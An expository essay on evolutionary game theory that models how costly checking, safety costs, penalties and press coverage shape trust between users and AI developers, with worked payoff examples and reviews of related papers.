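# Costly monitoring, costly safety and the evolution of trust

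## Evolutionary games, trust and the costs that matter

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour spreads through a population when whatever earns more becomes more common. John Maynard Smith and George Price started it in 1973 with an analysis of contests between animals. Unlike classical game theory, which is used to work out how rational players would act against each other, it does not assume rationality. Players carry a strategy, meet other players and collect payoffs, and successful strategies multiply. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Genes for a successful behaviour can leave more offspring, or people can copy others who are doing well, which is the process that matters for trust between people and firms.

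Much cooperation depends on someone checking that a partner behaves well, and on the partner behaving well. Both are costly. If checking costs too much, nobody checks, and partners then have little reason to keep behaving well. Whether trust survives depends on the size of a few costs and on who bears them.

### Payoff tables

A payoff table lists what each player earns for each combination of actions. The most famous example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) use in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, two cooperators earn 3 each (the reward, R), two defectors earn 2 each (the punishment, P), and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator earns 1 (the sucker's payoff, S). Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player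 does, so both defect and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the trust game, only one side faces that temptation. An investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as effectively a one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma. The investor is happy to deal with an honest trustee, but the trustee earns more by keeping the money.

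Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI product sits in the investor's chair. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, write down the game. A user adopts the product or refuses it, and a developer (their word is "creator") makes it safe or unsafe. The user gains b_u from a safe product and loses ℓ from an unsafe one. The developer gains b_c if the user adopts, and pays an extra c to make the product safe. Take b_u = 2, ℓ = 3, b_c = 4 and c = 1, numbers that serve only to keep the arithmetic easy:

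| | Developer makes it safe | Developer makes it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **User adopts** | user 2, developer 3 | user −3, developer 4 |
| **User refuses** | user 0, developer −1 | user 0, developer 0 |

In both rows, the developer gains exactly 1 by skipping safety, because it avoids the safety cost of 1. Users who expect this refuse the product, and everyone gets 0. If the developer had made the product safe and users had adopted it, users would have received 2 and the developer 3.

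If an unsafe developer expects to lose v = 2 to a regulator whenever a user adopts, its payoff in the top right cell drops from 4 to 2, and safety becomes the better choice as long as users adopt. If they refuse, there is no penalty, and safety still lowers the developer's payoff by 1. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds its penalty this way, so a fine larger than the safety cost does not restore a market that users have already left.

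### How strategies spread

For very large populations the standard tool is the replicator equation. If x is the share of players using a strategy, π is what that strategy earns and π̄ is the average over the whole population, then x changes at the rate

x × (π − π̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when it is below. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperators always earn 1 less than defectors, so their share x falls at the rate x(1 − x). A population that starts with 99% cooperators has only 1% after about nine units of time.

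A stable state is a mix of strategies to which the population returns after a small disturbance. Universal defection is stable here because a few cooperators would earn less than the defectors around them and dwindle. Universal cooperation is also a resting point, since there is no other strategy to copy, but a single defector is enough to upset it. The search for stable states can usually be limited to Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* notes that under most dynamics of this sort, only Nash equilibria can be stable.

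Some games have two stable states. With the payoffs changed to R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, cooperating earns more than defecting if more than two thirds of the others cooperate, and less if fewer do. Which strategy takes over depends on how many cooperate at the start. Traulsen and Hauert call the strategy that wins from the larger range of starting points risk dominant. Here that is defection, even though everyone would earn twice as much under universal cooperation as under universal defection. The risk-dominant strategy is also the one that earns more against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect (2.5 for defecting, 2 for cooperating). Bashir and colleagues use the term for a switch in one population while the other stays as it is. For a developer choosing between safe and unsafe when all users adopt, their test reduces to whether c is larger than v.

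Real populations are finite, and in finite populations luck matters. The usual model is pairwise comparison. A player with payoff f_A looks at a randomly chosen player with payoff f_B and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen and colleagues borrowed from statistical physics. The parameter β sets how much payoffs count. At β = 0, a player copies the other half the time, whatever the payoffs. At β = 1, a player copies someone who earns one point more 73% of the time, and at β = 0.1 only 52% of the time. Players therefore sometimes copy a worse strategy, which is how a population can leave a state in which everyone is doing the sensible thing.

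Suppose one newcomer turns up with a different strategy. What is the chance that everyone ends up copying it? That chance is the fixation probability. If the newcomer earns the same as everyone else, it is 1/N in a population of N. If the newcomer always earns d more than the others, write g = e^(−βd), and the probability is

1 / (1 + g + g² + … + g^(N−1)).

(When the advantage changes as the strategy spreads, each step has its own g, and products of these values replace the powers of g.) Bashir and colleagues and Perret and colleagues both use 100 developers and β = 0.1. With these settings and no penalty, a lone unsafe developer among safe ones earns 1 more than they do and takes over with probability 9.5%, compared with 1% for a neutral newcomer. A lone safe developer among unsafe ones has about one chance in 209,000 of taking over, whereas under the replicator equation it would have none.

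Newcomers keep arriving, through error or experiment. If they are rare enough, each one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives, so the population is nearly always uniform and occasionally jumps from one uniform state to another. The fixation probabilities give the odds of each jump, from which we can calculate the long-run share of time spent in each state. Most of the finite-population results on trust and AI safety take this form.

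### When two populations evolve against each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma everyone plays the same game and copies from the same pool. Users and developers do not. Users copy users and developers copy developers, while the payoffs of each group depend on what the other group is doing. Let x be the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who are safe. With the table's numbers and a penalty v, the two shares change at the rates

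x(1 − x)(5y − 3) for users, and y(1 − y)(vx − 1) for developers.

Adoption spreads when more than 60% of developers are safe. Safety spreads when x, the share of users who adopt, is larger than c/v, which is one half at v = 2. There are two stable states, one in which everyone adopts and everyone is safe, and one in which everyone refuses and everyone is unsafe. With no penalty, only the second state remains.

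*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the long-run calculation to games like this one and notes that the fixation probabilities can be simpler. While all users behave alike, a developer's advantage does not depend on how many other developers share the strategy, so the short formula above applies. With 100 users, 100 developers and β = 0.1, the table implies that without a penalty the population spends more than 99.9% of the time in the state where users refuse and developers are unsafe. At v = 2 it spends 53% of the time there and 47% in the state with safe products and full adoption. At v = 3 it spends more than 99.9% of the time in the safe, full-adoption state.

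The replicator equations give the same two stable states at v = 2 and at v = 3, and only the tipping point moves. The two methods can therefore give very different impressions of the same policy, though neither is wrong. However, the long run can be extremely long. At v = 2 the good state ends only when an unsafe newcomer succeeds against odds of 209,000 to one, and no industry will last long enough for the 47% figure to describe it. In practice, where the population starts may matter more than its long-run behaviour.

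The behavior of users and developers can also cycle without settling down. When users check less, developers are tempted to cut corners, which gives users reason to start checking again. Bashir and colleagues found such cycles in numerical runs with a checking cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 4 from a safe product.

### Two meanings of trust

So far "trust" could mean adopting, which is how most game theorists have used the word. In the trust game, trust is the money the investor sends. Bashir and colleagues complain that in earlier evolutionary models of AI governance, a user who adopts is by definition a user who trusts.

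The other meaning of trust is reduced checking. If I trust you, I do not have to keep looking at what you are doing. The idea goes back to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a way of making a complicated world manageable. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, turned it into strategies for repeated games, in which a player checks a partner every round until the partner has cooperated enough to be trusted, and only occasionally after that. On this view, trust is one of the causes of cooperation, but cooperation can happen without it. For example, a company that uses an AI system to draft contracts but has a lawyer reread every line relies on the system without trusting it.

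The definition of trust determines what researchers can measure. If trust means adoption, no one can test whether trust increases adoption. Asking people how they feel avoids that problem, but it relies on an inner state that an experimenter may be unable to observe, in a person or in a language model. Perret and colleagues propose instead giving people the option, each round, of paying to find out what their partner did, and counting how often they take it. They point to an earlier trust-game experiment in which people checked less once information had a price, and even less in later rounds. The same design would work for people who take advice from a chatbot and can pay to verify its answers.

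Counting checks is also an imperfect way to measure trust. A user who refuses a product never checks it either, so the count is meaningful only among people who rely on the partner. People also buy fewer checks when checks get more expensive, whatever they think of the partner. An experimenter who wants to compare trust in two systems therefore has to hold the price of checking fixed, which is difficult when one system is harder to check. Blind trust means relying on a partner without ever checking, while careful trust means checking until the partner has behaved well for long enough and then checking only occasionally. Both produce few checks late in a relationship, so an experimenter has to look at the early rounds to distinguish them.

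### Who pays for what

The checking cost, ε, is the user's cost of finding out once whether a partner behaved well. Han and colleagues divide it into the effort of remembering what a partner did and deciding how to respond, and the effort of finding out whether the action was good. The second part can be hard even for someone who saw the action, such as a user trying to tell whether a cash machine debited the right amount or a coffee machine is getting worse. Han and colleagues expect the cost to be higher with AI agents, whose workings are less transparent and whose designers may want to hide things. The user can also pay someone else to check. In the model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, journalists investigate developers and pass the expense on to their readers.

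The safety cost, c, covers extra development work and the effort of meeting safety requirements. In both user–developer models, the developer incurs it even if nobody adopts the product. The cost may include time as well as money. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) summarises work on AI races in which safe development is slower and more expensive.

The penalty, v, is the amount an unsafe developer expects to lose to sanctions, which is the chance of detection times the fine F. A fine of 20 with a one in ten chance of detection gives the v = 2 of the example above. Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection doubles v, though the two changes would probably not cost a regulator the same.

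Punishment also has a cost for whoever imposes it. In the races that Han describes, a company that sanctions a reckless rival slows both the rival and itself. Bashir and colleagues have no regulator among their players, so penalties in their model cost nothing to impose, whereas real inspectors have to be paid. Some of these costs arise even when everyone behaves well and others only when someone misbehaves, and this difference matters a good deal once groups have to fund their own enforcement.

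In any setting where trust might evolve, we can ask whether safe behaviour benefits the developer and whether checking benefits the user. Safe behaviour benefits the developer if it saves at least c in penalties or lost customers. A check is worth something only if it might change what the user does, so its value shrinks as more developers become safe. With the table's numbers and 90% of developers safe, a user who adopts without checking loses 3 one time in ten, so even a perfectly reliable check is worth at most 0.3. When 99% are safe, that maximum falls to 0.03, and a user does better not to check if checking costs more than that.

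## Paying to screen a stranger before a single deal

A homeowner who hires a roofer from out of town will probably never deal with him again. She cannot promise him more work if he does the job well, and he has done no earlier work for her to judge him by. She can hire him anyway, leave the roof as it is, or spend an afternoon calling his previous customers. Whether honest roofers survive in such a market depends largely on how much homeowners have to give up to make those calls.

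### When screening pays

Suppose a share p of partners is trustworthy, and that for a price ε the user learns for certain which kind of partner she has. (Inaccurate information lowers the value of screening.) Her options earn, on average:

- Refuse: 0
- Trust blindly: p·b_u − (1 − p)ℓ
- Screen, and deal only with trustworthy partners: p·b_u − ε

Screening beats blind trust when ε is below (1 − p)ℓ, the loss it prevents. It beats refusing when ε is below p·b_u, the gain it makes possible. It therefore pays only while p is above ε/b_u and below 1 − ε/ℓ. With too few honest partners there is hardly anyone worth finding, and with too few cheats there is hardly anyone worth avoiding. There is room between the two bounds only if

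ε < b_u·ℓ / (b_u + ℓ).

If b_u = 4 and ℓ = 6, the limit is 2.4. Screening is worth most at p = 0.6, where blind trust and refusing both earn 0. A screen then raises the user's payoff from 0 to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 before she pays for it, so no user would pay more than 2.4.

At ε = 0.6, screening is worthwhile from p = 0.15 to p = 0.9. As before, partners gain 4 from being trusted and lose 1 by behaving well. Assume users choose the option with the highest payoff at the current p, and partners copy whichever type earns more.

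When the honest share of partners is between 0.15 and 0.9, every user screens. Honest partners earn 3 and cheats earn nothing because no one deals with them, so honesty spreads. Above 0.9, users stop screening and trust everyone. Cheats then earn 4 while honest partners still earn 3, so cheating spreads until the honest share is back at 0.9. Below 0.15, users refuse everyone. Honest partners lose 1 and cheats lose nothing, so honesty dies out. The honest share therefore settles at 0.9 whenever it starts above 0.15.

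| Screening cost ε | Trust collapses from below | Honest share settles at | User's payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.5% | 99% | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 30% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 1.8 | 45% | 70% | 1.0 |
| 2.3 | 57.5% | 62% | 0.2 |

More than 60% of partners are still honest just below the limit, but just above it nobody screens at any p. Users then trust blindly as long as more than 60% of partners are honest, which lets cheats prosper until the share drops below 60% and everyone refuses. Someone who watched only the honest share would get little warning, although the users' falling payoffs would reveal the problem.

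### Why full honesty does not last

Suppose screening has worked well enough that 99% of partners are honest. A screen now prevents an expected loss of only 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 but costs 0.6, so no sensible user buys it. The next cheat then earns more than the honest partners, and others copy him until cheats are common enough to be worth screening for.

Users stop screening once the share of cheats falls to ε/ℓ, here one in ten. Halving the screening cost ε halves that share, but only free screening would eliminate cheats. A larger possible loss ℓ also means fewer cheats. With ℓ = 60 and the same ε, users keep screening until only one partner in a hundred is a cheat.

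At p = 0.9, screening and blind trust earn users the same, so they can do either. But p stays at 0.9 only if honesty and cheating also earn partners the same. An honest partner earns 3, and a cheat earns 4 from each user who does not screen, so a quarter of users must screen (in general, c/b_c of them). If the cost of behaving well, c, fell, fewer users would screen and the share of cheats would stay the same.

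Users earn 3 each in this state, compared with 4 if every partner were honest and nobody had to screen. Screening accounts for only 0.15 of the difference. Cheats take 0.45 from users who trusted them without screening, and the remaining 0.4 is what those users would have gained if their partners had been honest. Spending on screening therefore leaves out most of the loss that a screening cost causes.

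### A conscience that pays for itself

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) explained why someone might be reliably honest in a one-off deal, even though cheating pays better. He argued that a conscience can pay for itself in money, provided that other people can see it. A blush, for example, can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush can be a great advantage where a deal requires trust. Later models took up this explanation.

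Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt developed this idea in *Evolutionarily stable co-operative commitments* (2000). Their approach, indirect evolution, keeps rational choice but lets preferences evolve. People do what they like best given their feelings, and those feelings spread according to the material success of the people who have them. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt restate the model in *From Teleology to Evolution*. A first mover who refuses to trust gets s, one whose trust is rewarded gets 1, and one whose trust is exploited gets 0. The second mover gets r for rewarding trust, 1 for exploiting it and 0 if there is no deal. Both r and s lie between 0 and 1. Some people feel regret m when they exploit someone, and they prefer to reward trust if m is larger than 1 − r. The regret affects their choices but does not count towards their material success.

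Players know the share of trustworthy people and decide whether to buy information, at cost C, before learning their role. The information is useless to a second mover, so it has to be worth 2C to a first mover. If the information is perfect, the simple derivation applies exactly, with ε = 2C, b_u = 1 − s and ℓ = s, and the limit becomes 2C < s(1 − s). Setting s = 0.6 and C = 0.03 reproduces the worked example with every amount one tenth as large and the same collapse point (0.15) and settled share (0.9).

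The two versions differ below the collapse point. In the Güth–Kliemt game, honest people give up nothing until someone trusts them, so when everyone refuses to trust, honest people and cheats do equally well. Cheats gain an advantage because a few people trust them by mistake. Among developers, who bear the safety cost even if nobody adopts, honesty declines even without such mistakes.

Berninghaus and colleagues also solve a version in which players decide at the outset whether to be trustworthy. Even then, not all of them choose to be, because if they did, nobody would buy information and anyone who chose otherwise would go undetected.

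The assumption that everyone knows p deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. When most users trust blindly, they can learn p from how often they are cheated. But if everyone refuses to deal, there are no deals to learn from, so nobody would notice honest partners becoming more common. A real market might therefore stay shut even when p is well above the collapse point.

### When the habit of checking has to spread too

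So far, users have screened whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) drops this assumption. Some people are informed types, who always bear the cost C and always recognise a cheat, while the rest never know whether they are dealing with one. Informed and uninformed types become more or less common depending on how well they do, as do honest and dishonest types.

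The payoffs are slightly different. Refusing gives both players s, a deal with an honest second mover gives both r, and exploitation gives the first mover 0 and the second mover 1, with s < r < 1. By trusting, the first mover can therefore gain r − s or lose s. Informed types can do better than uninformed ones only if 2C < (s/r)(r − s), where the right-hand side is again b_u·ℓ/(b_u + ℓ). The balance point also has the familiar form, with an honest share of 1 − 2C/s and an informed share of (1 − r)/(1 − s).

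But the population circles the balance point indefinitely and never reaches it. While informed people are plentiful, honesty keeps spreading, even after it is so common that being informed is no longer worthwhile. Informed people then become rarer until there are too few to keep cheats down, honesty declines, and being informed becomes worthwhile again. Güth and colleagues show that the circling does not depend on the simple linear equations they start from. With those equations, the average honest share over a full cycle equals its value at the balance point, and the length of a cycle does not depend on C.

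Which version is more realistic depends on how quickly users can change their habits. A homeowner can decide this afternoon to call a reference, but a firm that has closed its vendor-vetting department will need a year or two to rebuild it, and cheats can do well in the meantime.

Güth and colleagues also found a possible way out of the collapse. Suppose some "zealots" always insist on knowing whom they are dealing with, even when screening isn't worthwhile. They seek out honest partners in a population where everyone else refuses to deal, which gives honesty a small advantage. Honesty can then spread until screening becomes worthwhile for ordinary people. Güth and colleagues add that mistaken trust in cheats could cancel this advantage.

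When partners pay for honesty in advance, a few users who screen at a loss are not enough to restore it. In the worked example, if a share z of users screens and the rest refuse the deal, an honest partner earns 4z − 1 and a cheat earns 0. More than a quarter of all users would therefore have to screen at a loss before honesty started to recover. Subsidizing screening, or having a public body screen for everyone, seems more promising than relying on that many users to do it.

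### Looking for someone else

In the models so far, a user who discovers a cheat can only walk away. In Frank's original model, she can find a better partner, and this changes the cost result. Uno (鵜野, 2021) rebuilds Frank's model step by step in the Japanese-language review *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*.

Two people can enter a joint venture with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, or choose a safe arrangement that needs no trust and pays as much as mutual cheating. Honest people never cheat and dishonest people always do. Everyone gives off a signal, such as a tone of voice or a blush, that tends to be stronger in honest people. If the signals are free to read and perfectly clear, honest people pair up with each other and dishonest people die out. If the signals of the two types overlap, both types survive.

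When reading signals costs C, Frank requires only that C be less than the extra gain from an honest joint venture over the safe arrangement. In the terms used above, this is ε < b_u, without the factor p, because one payment is enough to be matched with someone whose signal is equally strong. In the worked example of Uno, about 14% of honest people have signals that no cheat can match. Even when honest people are very rare, these few can find each other and do better than everyone else, so honesty grows from almost nothing and there is no collapse point.

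Frank's optimistic result depends on the user paying only once. Suppose she instead pays ε for every candidate she looks at and keeps looking until she finds an honest one. On average she looks at 1/p candidates and spends ε/p, which is worthwhile only if ε is below p·b_u, so the collapse point returns to its earlier value. Frank's result therefore fits a market with something like a public register, where one fee reveals who is honest, better than a market where she has to investigate every stranger separately.

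As in the simple derivation, nobody screens once enough people are honest, and cheats then gain ground. The example sets the gain from an honest partner equal to the loss from a cheat, and the cost of screening to a quarter of either. Screening then stops once 87.5% of people are honest. The simple derivation gives 75%, because there screening only prevents a loss, while in Frank's model it also supplies a replacement partner. The honest share settles below both thresholds, between 48% and 63%, because many cheats have signals good enough to pass.

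In Frank's model, the honest share also settles at a higher level when looking is costly than when it is free, which seems to contradict the table above. The models differ in what people do when they don't look. In the simple model they trust blindly, so a higher cost helps cheats. In Frank's model, around the point where the population settles, they retreat to the safe arrangement. This hurts cheats more than honest people, because cheats are more likely to have weak signals. A regulator who wants to predict how expensive checking will affect a market should therefore find out whether users buy anyway or stay away when they cannot check.

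### Cheats who learn to blush

The standard objection to Frank is that if looking honest is worth money, cheats will learn to look honest. Screening would then no longer help its user tell them from honest people, and anything that depends on it would fail. Frank anticipated this. In Uno's account, he replied that copying takes resources and is therefore imperfect. The viceroy butterfly has wing markings like those of the poisonous monarch and gets some protection without making any poison, yet the two have coexisted for a long time. Frank took this to mean that the copy is imperfect but that predators would need a great deal of effort to spot the difference.

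Screening requires a low ε, and it also requires that faking honesty cost more than being honest. Suppose a cheat can pay k to pass any screen. In the worked example he then earns 4 − k, while an honest partner earns 4 − 1, so faking is the worse choice as long as k is larger than 1, the cost of behaving well.

Work on signalling supports this kind of condition. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) modelled people who signal their quality by providing a benefit to their group. Honest signalling could be stable if the signal was sufficiently more costly for low-quality people, and it could spread from rarity if high-quality people were neither too common nor too rare, much like the range in which screening is worthwhile. Honest signals don't have to be costly, though. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) constructs cases in which signals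 stay honest at no cost to honest signallers, even though the two sides have conflicting interests, because the cost of lying deters it.

The cost of faking also varies among cheats. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a game in which a government meets people from two groups and looks for a particular trait. Those who lack the trait differ in how costly they would find it to pass as having it, so some get through while others don't try. Screening can survive this because it only has to be right often enough to be worth doing. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* makes the same point about animal signals, which need to be honest only on average to be stable.

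None of this guarantees that faking will stay costly. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between detection and deception, which may end in a standoff or leave one side ahead. Frank argued in 1988 that people should devote more resources to scrutiny when cheats do more harm, but cheats can also devote more to deception.

The psychologist Paul Ekman (1996) reports in *Why Don't We Catch Liars?* that most people cannot tell from someone's demeanour whether he is lying. Most liars make mistakes that an observer could detect, but observers usually miss them. This supports Frank's claim that mimicry is imperfect, but it undermines the idea that an ordinary person can read honesty from a blush with little effort.

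Güth and colleagues list a partner's looks, long acquaintance and detective services as ways of learning about him. A record of past jobs is harder to fake than a friendly face, but it takes longer to check. The homeowner who calls three former customers learns more than she would from a handshake. With 4 to gain and 6 to lose, the calls are worth making only if they cost her less than 2.4, however good the information is.

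## Users who rely on the press to tell safe AI from unsafe

Someone choosing a medical chatbot has no easy way to find out whether its developer tested it properly, but she can read what journalists say about it. Journalists have to be paid, and they are sometimes wrong. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues built their model to find out whether press coverage alone could make developers choose safety in a market without a regulator.

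The paper begins with cases in which press coverage changed a company's behaviour. In May 2024 Google's new AI answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. A post about it went viral, newspapers took up the story, and Google improved the feature. Apple apologised and switched to an opt-in system after the Guardian reported that its contractors were listening to Siri recordings. OpenAI removed contract clauses that barred departing employees from disparaging it after Vox exposed them. In all three cases the company reacted to a public outcry. The model covers a narrower case, in which users consult an outlet before adopting a product and an unsafe developer loses only the readers whom the outlet warns off.

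### Four kinds of user

Developers are safe or unsafe, with the same payoffs as before. Users have four strategies:

- Refuse every product.
- Adopt every product blindly.
- Follow a free outlet, whose verdict on a developer is no better than a coin toss.
- Follow a good outlet, which is right with probability q and costs the reader ε.

Readers adopt whatever their outlet recommends. If a share y of developers is safe, the four strategies earn, on average:

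- Refuse: 0
- Adopt blindly: y·b_u − (1 − y)ℓ
- Free outlet: half of what blind adoption earns
- Good outlet: q·y·b_u − (1 − q)(1 − y)ℓ − ε

The free outlet is never the best choice. Its readers miss half of the gain when blind adoption earns money, and they would do better not to adopt when it loses money.

### What accuracy does to both costs

The good outlet is worth most when blind adoption and refusing both earn 0, which happens when y = ℓ/(b_u + ℓ). At that point y·b_u and (1 − y)ℓ both equal b_u·ℓ/(b_u + ℓ). A reader gains q times this amount from safe products and loses 1 − q times this amount on unsafe ones, so the good outlet is worth buying only if

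ε < (2q − 1)·b_u·ℓ / (b_u + ℓ).

With q = 1 this is the limit for perfect screening.

Now take the developer's side. A reader of the good outlet adopts a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. All other users treat safe and unsafe developers alike. If a share g of users reads the good outlet, safety pays only if

c < (2q − 1)·b_c·g.

When b_u = b_c = 4, ℓ = 6 and every user reads the press, the limits are 1.92 for ε and 3.2 for c if the outlet is right nine times in ten (q = 0.9). If it is right only six times in ten (q = 0.6), both limits are a quarter as high, at 0.48 for ε and 0.8 for c.

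The last two columns of this table assume ε = 0.6 and c = 1:

| Accuracy q | Highest ε worth paying | Highest c if everyone reads | Reading pays when the safe share is between | Readers needed before safety pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.40 | 4.0 | 15% and 90% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 3.2 | 29% and 83% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 2.4 | 41% and 75% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 52% and 67% | 63% |
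| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.8 | never | 100% is too few |

As the press becomes less accurate, more developers must be safe before reading it is worthwhile, and users stop reading sooner. More users must also read it for developers to choose safety. With these numbers, both conditions fail below an accuracy of 62.5%.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues let each user follow only one source. Following the majority of three independent outlets, each right 60% of the time, would raise accuracy to about 65%. That would barely be enough here, and only if the three outlets together cost less than about 0.7.

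In effect, readers impose a penalty of (2q − 1)·b_c·g in lost sales, and no official has to collect it. Unlike a fine, this penalty shrinks when people stop reading. It also reflects only the harm that users expect to suffer themselves. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave out wider harms, such as biased decisions against minority groups, which a self-interested reader would pay nothing to prevent.

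### Why some developers always stay unsafe

As under perfect screening, complete safety cannot last, and false alarms give users a further reason to stop checking. When every developer is safe, a user who adopts without checking earns 4. With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.6, a user who reads the good outlet loses 0.6 by reading and misses one safe product in ten, so she earns only 3. Users therefore stop reading, and once fewer than 31% of them read, developers do better by being unsafe.

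The stability analysis of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. The state in which all developers are safe and all users adopt blindly is stable only if c is negative, which would mean that safety saves developers money. No other user strategy can sustain complete safety either, because users earn the most by adopting blindly when every product is safe.

This would hold even if information were free. At ε = 0 and q = 0.9, users do better to ignore the good outlet once more than 93% of developers are safe, because they then lose more from false alarms than they gain from warnings. Screening could eliminate cheats only if it were both free and perfect.

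The opposite state, where all users refuse and all developers are unsafe, is stable for any positive c. A lone safe developer pays c and sells nothing. A lone user who reads the press loses ε by reading and mistakenly adopts one unsafe product in ten, for a total loss of 1.2.

A balance point lies between these extremes, where 83% of developers are safe and 31% of users read the press while the rest adopt blindly. Users earn 2.3 each there, compared with 3.0 under perfect screening at the same cost. Under the replicator equations, reading and safety rise and fall in turn instead of settling at this point. Screening and honesty did the same when the habit of checking had to spread.

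### Where the simulations agree

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues used smaller payoffs, b_u = b_c = 0.4 and ℓ = 0.8. They set q = 0.9 and ε = c = 0.1 unless they were varying one of these. They usually started with a quarter of users following each strategy and half of developers safe. In their example of lasting cooperation under the replicator equations, users who read the free outlet and users who always refused soon disappeared, while readers of the good outlet and blind adopters rose and fell in turn. Cooperation required higher accuracy when either cost rose, as both limits imply.

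The reported threshold for the safety cost is about 0.25. The formula gives 0.32 if every user reads the press, but some users always adopt blindly, so we should expect a lower figure.

Their threshold for the price of information, about 0.35, is harder to accept, because the formula gives 0.213. At ε = 0.3, a user who adopted three products in ten at random would gain 0.12 on average from a safe developer and lose 0.24 to an unsafe one. A reader of the good outlet would gain 0.06 and lose 0.38. The reader does worse in both cases, so under the standard replicator equation her strategy must die out, leaving no reward for safety.

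They may have seen cooperation at such prices because it had not yet collapsed. If a quarter of users read the press at the start, safety spreads at first whenever c is below 0.08, and if c is very small, safety later declines very slowly. Their printed equations also contain an extra factor of 1 − x. This factor doesn't move the resting points, but it changes how fast each strategy spreads, so it can change which starting points end in collapse. The figure to rely on for the long run is 0.213.

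The same costs can produce either outcome, depending on how many developers are safe at the start. With c = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, a market that started with 50% of developers safe kept cycling, but one that started with 45% collapsed. At those costs, users benefit from reading whenever between 30% and 88% of developers are safe, but safety spreads only while more than 62.5% of users read. If a quarter of users read at the start, the safe share falls while the readership grows, and from 45% the readership grows too late to prevent the collapse.

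Of about 1.17 million evenly spaced starting points, 38.6% ended in collapse. This figure is a property of the equations and is little guide to how often real markets fail, since nobody knows where those start. The cooperation rate, which is the average of the share of safe developers and the share of products that users adopt, averaged 0.54 over all starting points. If the collapsed runs contributed almost nothing, the others averaged about 0.88, close to the 0.87 implied by the balance point. Because the rate counts adoption as well as safety, a market where everyone adopts and every product is unsafe would still score 0.5.

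Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 50 developers for 500 generations, with 100 runs for each setting and β = 1. About 1% of user updates and 2% of developer updates were random experiments. The results followed the same pattern, but the boundaries between success and failure were less sharp. In some runs, populations started in the collapsed state, with ε = 0.05 and c = 0.1. They consistently escaped and reached high levels of cooperation, which is impossible under the replicator equations.

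How reassuring this is depends on how often real firms try something unprofitable. In the simulations, developers regularly switch to safe AI at random, even while nobody is buying. The team describes its results as robust for experiment rates of 0.1 and above, which are higher than in the main runs. Real companies probably lose money on safety for no reason less often than that.

### Who pays for the investigation?

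In the model, the good outlet's price and accuracy are fixed, and it cannot go bankrupt. Each reader pays ε regardless of how many others read. But a real investigation costs roughly the same to produce however many people read it.

Suppose instead that readers split a fixed bill, and that each pays 0.6 at the balance point, where 31% of users read. If readership fell to 10%, the price per reader would rise to almost 1.9, just below the 1.92 at which no user should buy. The cycles repeatedly take readership below its balance point, so the outlet could close while products are at their safest, leaving nobody to report the next unsafe developer.

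The model also assumes that only people who pay for information benefit from it. But the pizza glue story reached many people who hadn't paid for it. If users can get an outlet's verdict free from a friend, each would prefer that someone else buy the subscription.

Research on reputation suggests how serious this can be. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, so a good reputation brings help from strangers. Reputations depend on someone observing what people do and passing it on. In *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, Suzuki and Kimura (2013) let an observer decide after each encounter whether to pay to pass on what happened.

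The proof takes only a few lines. A person's payoff is what she earns from giving and receiving help, minus the cost of reporting. Her reports affect other people's reputations but not her own. So if two people behave alike except that only one of them reports, the one who doesn't always earns more. This is true for any positive cost of reporting, any benefit of cooperation and any rule for judging people. Reporting therefore dies out, and cooperation then dies out too.

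Suzuki and Kimura also simulated populations of 200 for 1,000 generations. Cooperation did not evolve even when reporting reduced the reporter's payoff by only 1% of the benefit of being helped. They then added second-order observers, who could damage the reputation of anyone who failed to report. This worked only if the second-order observers' work did not reduce their own payoffs.

In the press model, by contrast, a user can sensibly pay up to 1.92 for information about a product worth 4 to her, but only because the model assumes she buys the information for her own use. If everyone can copy an outlet's findings, the situation is much closer to the one in Suzuki and Kimura, where any positive cost is too high.

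Laboratory evidence points the same way. In *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, people could share what they had learned about a partner from dealing with him. They shared less when sharing cost more and when they were competing with the people they would be informing. A logarithmic cost curve fitted the data best, which suggests that the first small cost reduces sharing more than later increases of the same size. Sharing also declined from one period to the next.

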